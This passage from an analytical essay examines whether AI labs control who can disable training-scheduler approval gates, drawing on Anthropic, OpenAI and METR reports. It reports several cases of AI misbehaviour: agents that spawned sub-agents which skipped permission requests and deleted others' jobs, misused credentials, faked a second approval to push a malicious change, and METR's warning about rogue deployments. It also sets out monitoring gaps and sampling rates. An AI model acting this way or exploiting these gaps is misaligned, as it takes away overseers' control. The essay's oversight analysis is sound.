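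The second-person approval and the security monitoring apply to those employees too, and Anthropic says the monitoring is designed partly to catch malicious insiders. But the company doesn't claim these measures would be enough, and it acknowledges that defending against such insiders would take more security investment than it has made so far. The August report keeps the exclusion. According to rud.is, Anthropic says in the report that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard.

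The exclusion concerns the theft of weights, so it isn't direct evidence about the scheduler. But a company that doesn't claim to stop its administrators from copying the weights, its most valuable asset, probably can't stop them from editing a job queue.

OpenAI says it screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for anomalous activity inside the company. It doesn't say which insiders it expects these measures to stop. Anthropic's exclusion makes its security look weaker, but outsiders can draw more definite conclusions from it.

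### A program that reads infrastructure code

In February 2026, Anthropic's program for reviewing infrastructure code ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's own models, and checked whether a change's effects matched its stated purpose. Anthropic said the review mainly helped with infrastructure code, because researchers merged their code into the main codebase less consistently.

A program of this kind should be good at finding a harmful line in a change described as routine maintenance. For example, it might flag a pull request titled "update machine labels" that also exempts a namespace from the approval gate. It would be less likely to flag an open proposal to raise the gate's threshold, since the stated purpose would match the effect.

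Anthropic also runs automatic tests of security rules that should always hold. In its example, a test checks that two machines that shouldn't exchange network traffic are unable to. A lab could test its gate similarly by regularly submitting a harmless job above the threshold and checking that the scheduler holds it. This would detect that someone had disabled the gate, whatever method they used, unless they had exempted only their own jobs.

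Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether the automated reviewer can block a merge, whether a person also has to approve it, or whether the scheduler's settings are part of the code under review. The company also found with its training environments that people can dismiss a program's correct warnings. The published evidence suggests that automated review makes it riskier for an insider at Anthropic to hide a change to the scheduler, but it doesn't show that two people have to agree to a change made openly.

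### Whether software enforced the 2026 pauses

In the summer of 2026, several kinds of training and testing stopped for safety reasons. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending manual review and others pending a better monitoring program. OpenAI paused training runs for two weeks, according to thezvi.

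Anthropic says that it paused the work but doesn't say whether software would have blocked a researcher who tried to continue. Thezvi doesn't mention a mechanism for OpenAI's pause. If a scheduler enforced such a pause, only people able to change its rule could have started a paused job. If managers only told staff to stop, anyone with permission to submit a large job could have continued.

A scheduler is an awkward tool for the pause that Anthropic describes. It normally has information on how many processors a job requests, but not on which training environments the job will load, so it could not block the risky environments and let the others run unless every job carried an accurate label. A block in the training software, which chooses the environments, would be simpler. Anthropic could have used the certification step for environments that it had already introduced during its April freeze.

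Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic describes a new classifier that enforces a rule in software. It monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar block enforcing the pauses, but this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the post is mostly about other measures.

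An instruction may well have been enough to stop the work. Large training runs involve many people, who would probably have noticed if one had continued for weeks against orders, but a small fine-tuning job would have been much easier to overlook. The companies could settle the question without revealing anything about their models by showing an auditor the rule that blocked the work, the records of when it was added and removed, and the list of jobs that ran in between.

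That evidence would matter more if developers agreed to slow down together. Anthropic has called for a verifiable mechanism to coordinate the pace of AI development across the industry. An outsider can verify an instruction to staff only by looking for its effects, and a competitor would have little reason to rely on it.

### AI agents with access to clusters

AI agents can now hold some of the rights that used to belong only to engineers. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that twelve months earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now calls that access routine and says it makes developers more productive. It accepts that the damage an agent could do grows with its access, but argues that safeguards and training have made such damage less likely. Whether any agent can change the scheduler isn't public.

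The type of account an agent uses affects what it can change and how easily its actions can be traced. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, describes agents that run under single-purpose service accounts, which have only the rights they need and aren't tied to any person's identity. An agent that triages support tickets would have no right to edit a job queue, and the log would show its actions under its own name. If an agent works through an engineer's login, it can do whatever the engineer can, and an investigator may struggle to tell which of them made a change.

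Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August report describes the incident in which agents deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster. According to rud.is, an employee had given an agent an open-ended task there, and old instructions led it to start more agents that could act without asking permission. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents. One of the additional agents deleted many jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because those jobs were missing.

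Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission requests. Thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on clusters with very sensitive resources.

The agent had enough access to delete other people's jobs from a cluster that Anthropic considers very sensitive, though nothing published about the incident suggests that it could edit an approval rule. The employee who set the task apparently didn't know what the agent was doing, so an approval gate that relies on engineers to supervise their agents would have failed too.

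Coverage is uneven where agents are monitored. Rud.is lists the sampling rates from the August report. One monitor covers all the output of common agent tools in which the model reasons at length, but not the requests that led to it. A second monitor covers both requests and output, for 25% of the actions with significant effects that common coding agents take and for 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. Raising a threshold may take a single action. If sampling is random, the second monitor would have a 25% chance of sampling that action if it belonged to the first group and a 0.2% chance if it belonged to the second. If an agent took ten actions in the first group, the chance of sampling at least one would be about 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

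These monitors check activity after it has happened, and about 50 cases a week go to a researcher for manual review. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic later clarified that this kind of testing had covered one key component rather than the whole system.

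Supervision by engineers is weaker still. Anthropic's coding agent usually asks users before running commands they haven't approved in advance. In its February report, Anthropic found that this check seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost all the commands people review are harmless. Most users also let the agent change code without asking.

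Agents don't always stay within their task. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely tried to force a change onto a repository's main branch, or used login credentials in ways its user hadn't intended. GitHub's branch protection would block the forced change by default. Misuse of credentials is harder to prevent, because a valid credential works no matter who uses it.

An agent with two accounts could also defeat a two-person rule. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with models whose usual safeguards were off, and in ten of the runs a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to rud.is. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project from one account and faked an approval from another. A lab would therefore want at least two people to approve any change to an approval gate with credentials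 that no agent can use, such as a hardware key that someone has to touch.

Agents also make it harder to count who can switch a gate off. The earlier rule was to count the people who can direct each powerful program instead of the program itself. This works for a deployment tool that only does what its files specify, but less well for an agent that may do something nobody asked for. A lab could use a separate line to report the agents that can switch a gate off and the number of people who can direct them.

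### What the law makes developers disclose

OpenAI's framework serves as its frontier AI framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires a description of how the company manages catastrophic risks. In the EU, it is the public summary of a longer document under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also covers cybersecurity. OpenAI says it designed the framework to meet the baseline requirements of both. The framework contains nothing about who can change the scheduler, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think either set of rules obliges it to make this public.

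The framework's section on change management covers only changes to the framework itself. Senior staff can propose an update, the legal department oversees it, and OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of its parent foundation's board and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. It then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI has not made the same commitment to publish changes that an engineer makes to the rule that decides which jobs can run.

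The framework's risk assessments also mostly start too late to cover an approval gate, which acts before a training run has produced a model to assess. They apply to models that OpenAI has deployed to outsiders and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The security section protects unreleased weights, but neither it nor the risk assessments cover the decision to start a run.

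Incident reporting might reveal some misuse. OpenAI examines each safety incident to decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The law might require one if an agent escaped control by changing the scheduler, because the framework counts a model's evasion of its developer's controls as a form of loss of control. It is less likely to require one if an engineer started an unapproved job, unless the job led to serious harm.

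OpenAI's framework doesn't mention New York or Illinois, so it doesn't show how the company interprets those states' rules. Regulators may also receive more information than the public does. Anthropic says it didn't design its risk reports to satisfy every legal requirement and that it covers some duties, including California's, in separate documents.

Politicians can ask AI developers to disclose more than the law requires, but the developers may not do so. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, US congressman Greg Casar asked the company for details. In a follow-up letter, his office listed the questions it considered unanswered or only partly answered, including which internal Anthropic systems a compromised model could reach. A full answer to that question would have covered whether such a model could reach the job scheduler.

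### Secrecy and confidential verification

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some of this information private. An attacker could use a list of the people who can change a scheduler to choose whom to bribe, threaten or impersonate, and could exploit any gaps in monitoring that a developer described. In its August report, Anthropic lists ten controls on model weights but redacts its caveats on six, without identifying which six, according to rud.is. Anthropic also left out the simple ways to disable its monitoring, partly to keep them out of the training data for future models, which might use them.

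The security argument for withholding information is strongest for names, technical details and known weaknesses, and much weaker for the total number of people with access. An attacker who was told that 41 people at a lab could switch off the approval gate would learn little, since any attacker would assume that a lab has administrators. A very small number might be more sensitive, because it would make each of those people a more attractive target, but a lab could publish a range such as "fewer than ten". A large number would mostly be embarrassing, which is not a security reason to withhold it.

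A developer could let an outsider inspect the details in confidence and publish only the conclusion. METR has done this on a related subject, the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but xAI did not. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information such as how staff used them.

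METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR was allowed to disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public version, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR also stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

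METR's main finding in the pilot was that the participants' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Such agents would need processors, so the scheduler is one of the places where a company could notice or stop them. Evaluators of AI agents therefore have their own reason to ask who or what can change the scheduler's rules.

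Anthropic gave METR non-public documents for the *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in which METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic for income might have found that conclusion harder to write. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models.

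Such reviews still depend on the company's consent, and Anthropic's policy requires them only in limited circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that an independent third party reviews a risk report if the company has a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar, and considers the report significantly redacted. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still has a section on external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for a review, but thezvi notes that it didn't do so for the August report.

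Many companies already let auditors test their security controls in confidence. OpenAI has SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and is certified under ISO 27001, an international security standard. Anthropic says it has tried to align its program broadly with the same standards. These audits can cover access rights and system changes, which is close to the controls needed for an approval gate. But the company and its auditor agree on which systems to include, and neither developer says whether its training scheduler is one of them, though a customer who can read the audit report could check.

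Since September 2026, AI companies have announced more outside scrutiny, including external auditors and evaluators who would be embedded in the companies. It is unclear whether either group will examine scheduler permissions. An evaluator who studies only models and test results would have no reason to see them, but one with access to permission lists, the repository's rules and three months of change records could count the people who can turn off the approval gate alone.
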